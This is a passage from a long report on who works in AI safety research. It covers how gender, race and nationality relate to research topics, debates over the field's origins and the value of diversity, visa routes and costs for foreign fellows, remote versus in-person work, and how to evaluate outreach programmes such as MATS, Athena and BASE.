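These are mostly different ways of working on the same risks. One person can study loss of control by examining a model's internals and another by drafting a treaty. Training may explain the pattern as well as values do, since women are less common in physics and software engineering than in the humanities. Berg and colleagues reported a difference closer to values, with women less in favour than men of controlling AI systems and more in favour of coexisting with them. But their sample of alignment researchers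 included only about a dozen women, too few to confirm this difference.

Across AI as a whole, research topics differ by gender and race. *Voices of Her* (2023) found that women were 18% of AI researchers on Google Scholar whose gender it could classify, but 27% of those in language processing and 13% of those in robotics. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) estimated authors' gender and race as probabilities. Women and Black and Hispanic authors seemed more likely than others to study machine learning's effects on society. Gender alone is a poor guide to who studies these effects, because Asian women were the least likely of the women to do so.

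Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, found a similar pattern in American science generally. They inferred the race and gender of first authors from their names across more than five million articles. Authors from underrepresented groups published disproportionately on topics connected with their own gender or race. Those topics attracted fewer citations, and authors from these groups were cited less than others even within the same topic.

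Rembrandt Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson found the same tendency among inventors in *Who Do We Invent For?* (2021). They analysed the text of American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to produce inventions aimed at women's health. The difference held within research areas, so it wasn't only due to women working in different branches of medicine.

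In both studies, people tended to work on problems that affected people like them, so a more varied field would plausibly do more research on discrimination, surveillance or unsafe AI answers in African languages. The studies are weaker evidence that composition changes research on human extinction, which would affect every group. Composition may therefore have far more influence on how much attention safety researchers give to unequal harms than on how they divide their time between risks such as engineered pandemics and loss of control.

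Personal experience can lead to research that others have overlooked. As a student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, found that face-detection software detected her face only when she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. One famous case can't show how often this happens, but staff at the large companies behind these products had either missed the flaw or left it unfixed.

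Worry may also affect women's behaviour more than men's. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), concerns about mental health, climate, privacy and jobs predicted how often people used generative AI, and predicted it better for women than for men in every age group. The study covers the general public rather than AI safety researchers, and these concerns may not be what causes people to use AI more or less.

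### Funders, employers and methods

Which research gets done depends partly on what funders will pay for. Travis Hoppe and colleagues (2019) studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. Black applicants more often proposed work on communities and health disparities, and applications on those topics won grants less often. Topic choice accounted for more than a fifth of the gap in success rates between Black and white applicants. Michael Lauer and colleagues (2021) later found that these topics did worse mainly because the institutes responsible for them funded a smaller share of the applications they received. Black scientists' different priorities therefore had less effect on American medical research than they would have with equal funding.

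In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers found that the US National Institutes of Health had to offer large sums to get scientists to move even slightly away from their usual topics. Funders may therefore influence a field mainly by choosing whom to support. If so, the effects of composition and funding are hard to separate, because a funder who prefers certain risks will recruit people who already care about them.

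MATS scores applicants partly on how they rank AI's risks, which could produce a group that varies in gender and nationality but agrees about what to study.

Employers can also change priorities without changing their staff, as the British government did when it ruled out a focus on bias at the AI Security Institute. Most frontier labs' published safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to *Whose Safety?*, Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions because they also cover discrimination. These frameworks influence which tests a lab builds, and therefore what its researchers work on.

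Technology also affects which risks are studied. Among the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, the share about interpretability or other ways of understanding models fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025. The share about attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60% as chatbots spread. The 2020 figures are imprecise because they come from only 34 papers. Still, women's share of AI authors hardly changed over those years, so gender balance is a poor explanation for such a large shift. The arrival of many mainstream machine-learning researchers may have contributed.

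Research topics can also differ between regions for reasons that have little to do with values. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* reports that Asian institutions employed 6% of the leading researchers on semantic parsing (turning sentences into formal representations) and 48% of those on entity recognition (finding names in text). Particular laboratories, supervisors or commercial uses are more likely explanations for this gap than values, and they could also account for regional differences in safety research.

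The best evidence that composition has an effect of its own comes from universities that used to admit only men. Francesca Truffa and Ashley Wong compared American universities that began admitting women between 1960 and 1990 with other universities, before and after the change. The universities that made the change then published more research on gender-related topics. This before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a simple comparison of male and female authors. But the study looked at research on gender, where the effect is probably strongest.

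### Race and social harm in safety papers

In November 2026, Mírian Silva of Black in AI Safety & Ethics and Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society published *Whose Safety?*, which examines how safety research treats harm to people, and to Black people in particular. They used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, by title and abstract, into safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. They then used a second model to check the safety and ethics papers and record which harms, methods and communities each mentioned.

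| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Mention race | 8 (0.4%) | 442 (10%) |
| Name Black communities | 0 | 77 (1.8%) |
| Use automated metrics as evidence | 94% | 69% |
| Include studies of people | 1% | 11% |

Six of the eight safety papers that mentioned race did so only because it was a category in their data. Of the other two, one presented an interpretability method for image generators and applied it to bias, and the other drew on Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss the control of very powerful AI. Across all the conferences, 254 papers focused on race, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers.

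Silva and Oduro interpret these results using the work of the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he stood for all humanity. They conclude that whether researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it rather than on how severe it is.

Part of the result follows from the definitions. Each paper could belong to only one class, and the instructions classed research on discrimination as ethics. They defined ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, so most ethics papers were bound to mention such harms. They also didn't count a catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people, so a paper on preventing an engineered pandemic would be among the 89% of safety papers that mentioned no such harm, unless it also mentioned one that did count.

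Silva and Oduro acknowledge that classifying race research as ethics is "partly true by construction", so they use three other measures: how often safety papers mention race, the vocabulary that abstracts use for racial harm, and where the papers appeared. The count of mentions still depends on the definitions, because the model had already classified most papers about race as ethics. Place of publication is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's classification.

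The definitions can't explain everything. Silva and Oduro describe at least six ethics papers showing that methods such as toxicity filters or alignment training harm speakers of African American English. One could reasonably call these safety papers, because they test safety measures. Reclassifying six would raise the number of safety papers that mention race from eight to 14, still under 1%. Safety papers could also have mentioned race in passing, but hardly any did so in their abstracts. Some may have discussed it in the body, which the models didn't read.

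The study measures what papers contain and not who wrote them, which is a more basic problem for a claim about composition. A Black researcher could have written any of the 2,174 safety papers that don't mention race. Very few of the safety papers dealt mainly with the dangers the founders feared, so the results don't fit a simple explanation in which those fears crowded out everything else. Conference papers tend to address problems that a researcher can score automatically, and both racism in institutions and loss of control over future systems are hard to measure with a benchmark.

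### The argument about the field's roots

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres offer a historical explanation for what the field studies. The acronym covers seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres, a philosopher who used to support longtermism, argue that these movements share members, donors and ideas, and that they descend from eugenics.

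Gebru and Torres start their argument with twentieth-century eugenicists such as Julian Huxley, who led the British Eugenics Society and popularised the word "transhumanism". Later transhumanists turned from controlling who had children to enhancing people with technology, but many still believed that people can be ranked by intelligence. Some came to see superintelligent AI as both the route to a perfect future and the greatest threat to it. Gebru and Torres argue that this way of thinking helped start the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that it makes harm to marginalised people seem minor next to the fate of trillions who might exist one day. They would rather developers built systems with a defined purpose, because engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

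Critics, including Ozy Brennan in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), reply that the acronym groups together people who disagree about the central question. Some of its supposed members want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, while others campaign to stop it. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh (2023) defend transhumanism's left-wing tradition and compare the theory to a conspiracy theory. A bad origin also doesn't make a claim false. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, doesn't depend on Huxley's opinions.

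Gebru and Torres can accept that last point and still argue that history explains which dangers received attention and money first. Their argument is strongest for the older organisations, whose founders and funders often came from effective altruism or rationalism. It is weaker for Andrew Yao in Beijing, or for the many conference paper authors with no recorded tie to the safety network. It is also about ideas more than demographics. If Gebru and Torres are right, recruiting more women or more Africans who share the founders' outlook would do little to change the research.

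### Hong and Page's theorem

Some people defend diversity with mathematics instead of history. In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group does better than a group of the best individuals.

They consider a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value *V(x)*, and exactly one best solution. A person who starts from solution *x* searches for improvements and stops at *φ(x)*, which is never worse than *x*. In a group, one person starts where another has stopped, and they continue until nobody can improve on the result. The theorem needs these conditions:

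- Nobody finds the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one type of person can find an improvement.
- One type of person is better on average than all the others.
- The pool of candidates and the groups are both large enough.

Suppose, for example, that four solutions have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ana can get to 4 from 1 or 2, but if she starts at 3 she stays there. Ben can get to 4 from 3, but if he starts at 1 or 2 he stays there. Ana's average result over the four starting points is 3.75, and Ben's is 2.75. Two people who think exactly like Ana still average 3.75 because they get stuck in the same place, while Ana and Ben together always reach 4.

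In a very large pool, the top individuals are all copies of the best type, so they can't help one another. A large random group almost certainly includes someone who can help whenever another member gets stuck.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial, because its assumptions guarantee that the random group contains everyone it needs and that the "best" group has identical members. She also showed that the theorem as published needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value, and argued that Hong and Page's computer simulations showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Daniel Singer answered the last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) with simulations in which groups chosen for their diversity did better than random ones. Patrick Grim and colleagues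 (2019) found that expert groups do better when similar solutions have similar values, because skill on one problem then carries over to another.

Thompson is right that the theorem can't support a general claim that diversity beats ability. It has two further limits when applied to AI safety. First, it concerns diversity of search methods, and two people of different gender or nationality may have learned the same methods on the same doctoral programme. Second, it assumes that everyone agrees on the value of every solution. The argument over which risks to study is largely about what to value, so the theorem can't be used to choose between work on racial bias and work on biological weapons.

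Differences in background are more useful when people share a goal. For example, a team looking for ways around a model's safeguards agrees on what counts as success. Tests have found weaker safeguards outside English, so a Thai or Amharic speaker may find failures that a better programmer would miss. The team still needs people who can do the task.

### Whether it matters who raises a risk

Some researchers think the field's composition is irrelevant because a risk's importance doesn't depend on who raises it. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, expressed a strong version of this view in a 2023 interview quoted in *Whose Safety?*: "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter." If the chance of extinction is high enough, and research can reduce it, a field of any composition should prioritize that research.

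The principle is correct, but it applies to risks that someone has already noticed and described well enough to assess. A pathogen would be just as dangerous if nobody had thought of it, but nobody would be working on defences. Researchers also have to decide where to look, which reports to believe and what evidence would change their minds. Composition could affect those decisions even among people who would all agree once they had the same evidence. A programme that chose researchers for their background could also do harm if they were less able to do the work.

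MATS already has much of the data for a first study. Its applicants rank AI's risks and choose a research track, and many also give their gender. MATS could test whether men and women rank the risks differently, and whether the rankings predict which track people choose among those with the same kind of degree. Some applicants will have given the ranking they thought reviewers wanted, so an anonymous survey after admissions decisions would help check the results.

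Separating researchers' own priorities from their funders' would take an experiment. A funder could randomly assign 800 eligible researchers, half of them women, to one of two calls for proposals, one limited to catastrophic risks and the other open to work on any serious harm from AI. With 200 men and 200 women in the open call, the funder could reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in how often men and women proposed studying a given risk. The same design would work for comparing researchers from different regions.

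If the two groups proposed the same risks even in the open call, changing the field's gender balance would probably have little effect on which risks it studies. If they differed there but proposed much the same work in the restricted call, their priorities would differ, but funders' rules would be keeping that difference out of their proposals. Researchers don't always study what they propose, so the funder should also fund a random sample of the good proposals and check three years later which risks the researchers had studied.

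## Moving researchers across borders, or working at a distance

Many of the field's fellowships and jobs are in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, so immigration rules affect who can take them. Roughly half of MATS's fellows are international, though some probably lived in the United States or Britain before they applied. American rules have changed repeatedly since September 2025, so anyone planning a move would do well to check the official fees and dates before paying.

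### The H-1B visa

The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreigner for a job that normally requires a degree in a specific field. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Far more people want one, so each March the government holds a lottery for jobs that can start in October. The lottery for the 2026 fiscal year selected about 35% of registrations.

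Under a rule that took effect in February 2026, a registration at the highest of four wage levels goes into the draw four times and one at the lowest level goes in once. The government estimated that this would give registrations at the highest level a 61% chance of selection and those at the lowest 15%. An experienced engineer at a lab therefore has much better odds than a junior research assistant.

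In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker from abroad, on top of ordinary fees of about $2,000 to $5,000. The order covered only petitions filed after 21 September, according to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. It generally exempted ordinary renewals and people already in the country on student visas, according to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*. The government could also make case-by-case exceptions in the national interest, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The order therefore gave foreign graduates of American universities an advantage over candidates living abroad.

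Twenty states sued, and in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the fee, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. He ruled that the administration had exceeded its authority by raising the fee without congressional approval (Wiseman, 2026, *What to know about Trump's $100,000 fee on H-1B visas*). The next month an appeals court refused to put the ruling on hold (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). On 18 September, Trump extended the order for another year (White House, 2026, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*). The extension doesn't overturn the ruling, so employers don't have to pay the fee unless a higher court reverses the decision.

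The government is also trying to create a permanent fee by regulation. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), proposed in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit.

Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the limit, so they skip the lottery, can file at any time of year and would not pay the proposed fee. Safety non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research would probably qualify for the exemption if they could prove that research is one of their fundamental activities. Anthropic and OpenAI probably would not, because they operate as companies. The 2025 order made no general exception for non-profits, so they would have to pay if the courts revived it.

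A frontier lab could absorb such a fee more easily than a small organisation. A funder could pay for nearly five places at the Cape Town fellowship with $100,000. Large companies can also hire abroad. Britta Glennon found in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024) that American multinationals hired about 0.4 people at their foreign branches for each H-1B visa that the government denied them. A lab can employ someone in London for a year and then often transfer them to California on an L-1 visa, which has no lottery, but a Berkeley non-profit with 15 staff and one office can't do this.

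As a side effect, the fee may have improved the chances of safety researchers and other applicants in the H-1B lottery, because large IT outsourcing firms cut their registrations by 92%, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year*.

### Other American routes

| Route | Who qualifies | Approximate government fees | Usual wait | Usual way it fails |
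|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-1A | People with "extraordinary ability" and an American employer or agent | $500 to $1,700, plus about $3,000 for a fast decision | Three weeks with the fast service, otherwise months | Too little proof of recognition |
| J-1 | Visitors whom an approved sponsor accepts | $400 to $650 | One to several months | Refusal or delay at the consulate |
| Green card, without an employer | Leading researchers, or people whose work serves the national interest | $2,500 for someone already in the country | A year to more than ten years | A long queue for the applicant's country of birth |

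These fees are the government's 2025 and early 2026 rates. Lawyers often cost more, commonly $5,000 to $15,000 for an O-1 or a green card.

The US sets no annual limit on O-1A visas, but an applicant usually has to meet at least three of eight criteria, which include major awards, published articles, reviewing others' work and an important role at a distinguished organisation. Someone with several conference papers, a record of reviewing and strong letters from independent experts may have a good case only a few years after graduating. A researcher whose best work appeared on LessWrong may have a harder time, because the official reading the petition has no reason to know that people in the field take such posts seriously. Applicants can prepare by publishing some of their work at conferences and accepting invitations to review.

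Fellowships more often use the J-1, a visa for exchange visitors. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, hosts J-1 research scholars for between three weeks and five years. It warns that any unused part of the five years is lost. Someone who finishes early generally can't start another stay as a research scholar for two years. A short-term scholar can stay for only six months but avoids that restriction. A fellow who hopes to return for a job therefore has reason to ask the sponsor which category it will use.

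Some J-1 visitors must also spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B visa, unless the government waives the rule, according to Berkeley Lab's *Career Hires*. The rule mostly affects people with government funding or skills their home country has listed as scarce. It doesn't block an O-1 visa, so fellows have another reason to build a publication record.

The US government tried to limit how long foreign students and journalists could stay, but a judge struck down the policy on 16 November 2026 (Oduah, 2026, *US judge tosses new visa rules for Nigerians, other foreign students, journalists*). The original proposal also covered exchange visitors, so J-1 sponsors should check how the ruling affects them.

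Green cards give permanent residence, and researchers can apply for some kinds without a job offer. The wait is often the difficulty, because the United States limits each country's share of employment-based green cards. People born in India can wait more than a decade in the category that includes national-interest cases.

In August 2026, a judge threw out a policy that had suspended immigrant visas for 75 countries, including Nigeria (PBS News, 2026, *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas*; Vanguard, 2026, *US judge strikes down Trump visa ban affecting Nigeria, 74 other countries*). Within a week, the administration announced a worldwide pause on immigrant visa appointments while consular officers trained on new screening rules (Ukoh, 2026, *What Does Trump's Visa Pause Mean for the Nigerian Creative?*). People already living in the United States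 can often apply without a consular appointment, so such a pause mostly affects those who haven't moved yet.

### Two fellows with places in Berkeley

Suppose MATS offers places in its winter 2027 programme to one person in India and another in Nigeria. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the programme runs from 19 January to 10 April. MATS pays $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, compared with $15,000 for the summer 2026 programme. It also covers travel, housing and weekday meals.

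MATS provides J-1 visas, and offers go out in early to mid-November. The Indian fellow's dates might look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 November 2026 | MATS makes the offer |
| 10 December | The fellow receives the sponsor's J-1 document |
| 17 December | The fellow attends an interview at an American consulate |
| Late December | The visa arrives if there are no further checks |
| 15 February 2027 | The visa arrives if further checks take 60 days |

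The estimate of a month for the sponsor's paperwork is based on Berkeley Lab's process, and MATS may be faster or slower. Expecting an interview a week later is optimistic, since consulates in India have often had long queues. Berkeley Lab says extra security checks take 60 days on average and nobody can speed them up. A check that long would make the fellow miss almost four of the 12 weeks. MATS reduces the stipend for people who take part for less time, so the delay could cost the fellow about $6,400 unless they could start remotely. It would be sensible to ask the mentor about a remote start as soon as the offer arrives.

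The fees are small. The visa application fee is $185, and the fee for the government's visitor-tracking system is $220. Congress also approved a $250 "visa integrity fee" in 2025, which would bring the total to $655, or about 3% of the stipend. The fellow might also owe tax and have to pay for a trip to the consulate. Refusal is a bigger risk than cost. J-1 applicants have to convince an officer that they intend to go home, which can be difficult for a young person with no dependants who hopes for a career in Berkeley.

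The Nigerian fellow probably can't come to Berkeley. Since 1 January 2026 the United States has partly suspended visitor, student and exchange visas for Nigerians, according to allAfrica's *U.S. to Partially Suspend Visa Issuance for Nigerians, 18 Other Countries* (2025). People affected can still apply and book an interview, but officers may have to refuse them (the State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals*). Nigerians who already have a valid J-1 visa can still use it, according to Channels TV's *Nigerian Students With Valid F1, J1 Visas Not Affected By Presidential Proclamation*.

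Court rulings don't seem to have solved this problem. In June, a judge struck down a policy that had delayed work-permit and green-card decisions for Nigerians and 38 other nationalities (allAfrica, *Nigeria, 38 Others to Benefit As U.S. Judge Strikes Down Trump's Policies*, 2026), but those decisions are separate from issuing new J-1 visas. The August ruling concerned permanent immigration.

MATS tells people with American visa problems that it can probably support them from its London office, but it doesn't help with British visas. Two months is very little time to get one without help. The Nigerian fellow's most realistic option is to work remotely. MATS decides this case by case, and the decision depends mainly on the mentor.

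The embassy's list of suspended visas doesn't include the H-1B or O-1. Among Nigerians, an established researcher with an American job offer may therefore have more options than a student with a three-month fellowship. The December 2025 restrictions didn't cover Kenya or South Africa, where two of the best-known African safety groups work, so even if MATS chose fellows without regard to nationality, its Berkeley group could include Kenyans but no newly arrived Nigerians.

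Fellowships also differ in how much money a newcomer needs at the start. Constellation pays Astra fellows $8,400 a month for five months but doesn't list housing or flights as benefits. A fellow who rents a flat for $2,500 a month might need $5,000 for the first month's rent and deposit, plus perhaps $1,500 for a flight, before the first payment arrives. MATS pays less each month but may be easier for someone without savings to accept. Both Astra and Constellation's visiting fellowship offer visa guidance, though applicants may need to ask whether that includes finding a J-1 sponsor.

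### Britain and Canada

Britain's Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer. Applicants usually need an endorsement from an approved body, such as the Royal Society or UKRI, though some research grants and prizes are enough by themselves. In 2025 the application cost £766 and the health surcharge £1,035 a year, so a three-year visa cost £3,871 in total. Endorsement can take up to about eight weeks and the visa another three. The risk of refusal is highest at the endorsement stage, where a newcomer with one workshop paper may have too little evidence of promise.

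A Skilled Worker visa requires an employer with a sponsor licence and, since July 2025, generally a salary of at least £41,700. Recent graduates and some people with doctorates can qualify on less. The fees for three years were almost the same as for Global Talent. The employer also paid £525 to sponsor someone and sometimes an annual charge, from which many research jobs are exempt. The route often fails because a small organisation has no licence. Getting one takes about two months, so it helps to apply before finding someone to hire.

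Canada offers employers of some technical specialists a service that aims to issue work permits in two weeks. In 2025 the employer paid C$1,000 and the worker about C$240. Researchers can also work at a publicly funded university, or an institute affiliated with one, for up to 120 days a year without a work permit. A safety researcher could therefore spend four months with a group in Montreal or Toronto, though Indians and Nigerians normally still need a visitor visa. In its November 2025 budget, the government promised a faster route for people with H-1B visas.

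A researcher may lose little by choosing Britain or Canada over the United States. In *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (2016), Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie compared foreign scientists with American doctorates whose Fulbright grants required them to go home with similar scientists who could stay. Those who had to return to poorer countries published much less than those who could stay, while those who returned to rich countries did about as well. The study covered earlier generations of scientists in many fields, before AI safety had its own hubs, but it suggests that the quality of the place where a researcher works matters more than whether it is in America.

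### Remote programmes

SPAR matches people with mentors for part-time projects that last about three months and are mostly online. Participants can keep a job or stay at university, and they don't need a visa. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, forms small teams around a proposed project and now also works mainly online. In 2024 Arb Research, a consultancy, estimated that the camp had spent roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new safety researcher it produced. The higher figure is close to what MATS spends on one winter fellow's stipend, housing and travel. The estimate relied on participants' judgements of what they would otherwise have done, so it could be far off.

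Apart Research organises hackathons that people can join online or at local sites. By mid-2025 it had attracted more than 3,000 participants to over 40 events. Participants can find out in a weekend whether they like the work. Most projects end with the event, but Apart invites some teams to develop theirs into papers, which gives them longer contact with experienced researchers.

None of the three seems to publish a full list of participants by country along with what they did later, so it is impossible to tell whether remote programmes mainly help people in cities like Lagos and Bogotá or give students in cities like London and Boston another credential. Many participants may also drop out, as they did in AI Safety East Africa's courses.

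Remote places at the major fellowships may lead to better results because they give fellows more time and money. Many of the remote fellows at MATS have been in its extension, so they already had a mentor and contacts from the main programme. Extensions now last six to 12 months, and around 80% of those who apply get one. But MATS doesn't report outcomes for remote fellows separately, and the people it lets work remotely may differ from its other fellows.

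### Whether distant teams produce less original work

The largest study of the question is *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023), in which Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu analysed 20 million papers and four million patent applications. They measured whether a paper had displaced earlier work by looking at later papers that cited it or its references:

*D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)*

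Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. If a paper gives a field a new starting point, people stop citing what came before it, and *D* is above zero. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, *D* is 0.4.

About 28% of papers by teams in a single city had a *D* above zero, compared with 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. Distant teams did worse in every field and period and at every team size. One reason may be that, according to authors' statements about who did what, members of distant teams were less likely to conceive the research together and more likely to share technical tasks such as analysing data.

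For *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation* (2022), Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned pairs to think of new uses for a product, either in the same room or by video. Pairs on video produced an average of 14.7 ideas, 12% fewer than the 16.8 from pairs in the same room, but were just as good at choosing the best idea. Brucks and Levav found a similar drop in ideas among engineers at a telecommunications company. They attribute the drop to people staring at the screen, which seems to narrow their thinking.

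*Disrupting Science* (2022), by Frey and Giorgio Presidente, examined more than ten million teams and found, however, that distant teams had become more likely than local ones to produce disruptive papers since about 2010. Frey and Presidente consider better communications technology a plausible reason. Frey also worked on the study that found a penalty for distance, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in method rather than from rival camps. It leaves the current size of the penalty uncertain.

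Working at a distance may also harm safety research less than these averages suggest. A team that tests a model in ten languages needs people who know those languages, wherever they live, and can divide much of the work into separate tasks. Developing a new theory of why models deceive people is more likely to require long, unplanned conversations. AI tools can now do much of the coding that a remote researcher might once have needed a colleague's help with. They may help less with choosing research questions, though no good study seems to have tested this in safety teams.

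Occasional travel may make up for much of what researchers lose by working far apart. Christian Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé found in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (2020) that when a low-cost airline opened new routes between American cities, collaboration between scientists in the connected cities increased by 30% to 110%. Good scientists in weaker local environments benefited most, which suggests that travel grants would most help isolated safety researchers, provided they can get visas.

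### Choosing between them

| | Moving to a hub | Working remotely | Joining a local group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the researcher | Rent, visa and deposit, unless a fellowship pays | Mostly time | Usually very little |
| Mentoring | Frequent, including unplanned help | Often one call a week | Depends on who lives nearby |
| Access to labs | Personal contact and sometimes internal tools | Public models, plus what a mentor can share | Mostly public models |
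| Job prospects | About 80% of MATS alumni work in safety | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

Someone deciding whether to move can't use the 80% as their odds, because MATS had already selected those people from a large pool and some of them attended remotely. Still, employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust when hiring, so a remote researcher is better off with a mentor who is willing to recommend them than with one who is merely famous. A local group can provide company and a first project, but someone who wants a research job will usually need a mentor elsewhere as well.

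An organisation that has found a good candidate abroad can often start them on a remote contract while it prepares a visa application. It can hire the person as a contractor where local law allows, or use an "employer of record", a company that formally employs people in their own country and usually charges several hundred dollars a month. The organisation should also budget for two or three visits, in London, Toronto or Nairobi if the person can't enter the United States. If the work goes well, the papers and references from the remote work will strengthen an O-1 petition or a Global Talent application.

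## Running programmes to widen participation and telling whether they work

Programmes to widen participation act at different stages. Outreach finds people who would not otherwise have applied, training prepares them, selection decides who gets a place, and retention helps people stay once they have a job. Because men and women pass MATS's selection at similar rates, the other stages probably offer more room to improve the gender balance. Most existing programmes do outreach or training. None seems to have published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part.

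### Outreach, training and mentoring

Weekend events reach the most people. 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety* reports that Apart Research's Women in AI Safety hackathon attracted more than 350 participants worldwide in March 2025, and that five teams in Paris submitted projects. Finding out what participants do afterwards is harder. Apart's Bogotá event drew 33 people, but *Running the Bogota hub* reports only 16 answers to one follow-up survey and nine to another.

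Claire Short launched Athena, the mentoring programme for women, in November 2023. Its first round in early 2024 had 12 mentors and 13 fellows, who spent a week in Oxford and then worked remotely for two months. Athena offered travel money to people who couldn't otherwise attend. Some fellows went on to MATS, but the MATS mentor Neel Nanda pointed out that they might have got in anyway and asked for evidence that Athena had made a difference. Short replied that she hadn't asked participants this directly. The closest question in Athena's surveys was whether the programme would offer advantages they couldn't find elsewhere, and ten of 12 said yes. This measures their expectations more than the programme's effect. Athena's latest public call appears to be *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*, for a ten-week round.

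Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE), where Mírian Silva worked on *Whose Safety?*, began in late 2025. Within about two months, more than 400 people registered interest in its fellowship and more than 50 applied to be mentors. BASE asked donors for $350,950 to train 30 fellows for 12 weeks, or about $11,700 each. It has raised about $15,000 in a year, two-thirds of it from Ryan Kidd of MATS, who also advises BASE. It still trained 20 fellows in its first cohort, and it sought mentors for another fellowship in autumn 2026.

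BASE's *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research* describes a cheaper plan. BASE already teaches ARENA's technical course online to 20 people at weekends, and it wants to add a 16-week version in February 2027, partly at FAR.Labs in Berkeley. The two courses would cost $50,000, or $1,250 per participant. The stipend budget averages only $220 each, so people who need to give up paid work to take part would still struggle.

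Magnify Mentoring is larger and less specialised. It began in 2019 as WANBAM, a network for women, trans and non-binary people interested in effective altruism. Mentees can work on any cause, and they talk to a volunteer mentor for 60 to 90 minutes a month for six months. In 2024–25 the programme had 203 mentees from 51 countries, and survey respondents reported 24 changes of plan. Open Philanthropy's *Magnify Mentoring* describes a past grant of $320,000 over two years, which would come to about $790 per mentee at 203 mentees a year. Magnify took applications again in early 2026. Because it also helps people who already have jobs, it is one of the few programmes that could improve retention.

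Separate travel funds for under-represented groups seem to be rare in AI safety. In the wider machine learning field, Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning have long helped people attend major conferences. Safety fellowships more often pay for travel and housing for everyone they admit, which helps people without savings, but only once they are admitted.

### The effect of MATS's central review

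After introducing its central, partly blinded review in summer 2026, MATS found no dramatic change in outcomes by gender. Women's pass rate was 7.0%, compared with 8.4% over the previous three cohorts, while men's rose from 8.1% to 8.3%. Women's pass rate thus fell by 1.6 percentage points relative to men's. Allowing for chance, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 5.6 points to a rise of 2.4. When only about 8% of people pass, that range includes both serious harm and a useful improvement.

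The number of people needed in each of two groups to detect a difference between pass rates *p₁* and *p₂* is roughly

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 7% to 9%, the formula gives about 2,900 people per group. In the summer 2026 cohort, 430 people reported that they were women. Two groups of that size would be enough to reliably detect a rise from 7% to nearly 13%, but not a smaller one.

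Waiting for more cohorts won't fully solve the problem, because the three cohorts before the change had only 559 women and MATS can't add more to them. Even with unlimited later applicants, MATS would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 9%. The comparison is also less clear because MATS had already centralised part of the review in the winter 2025–26 cohort.

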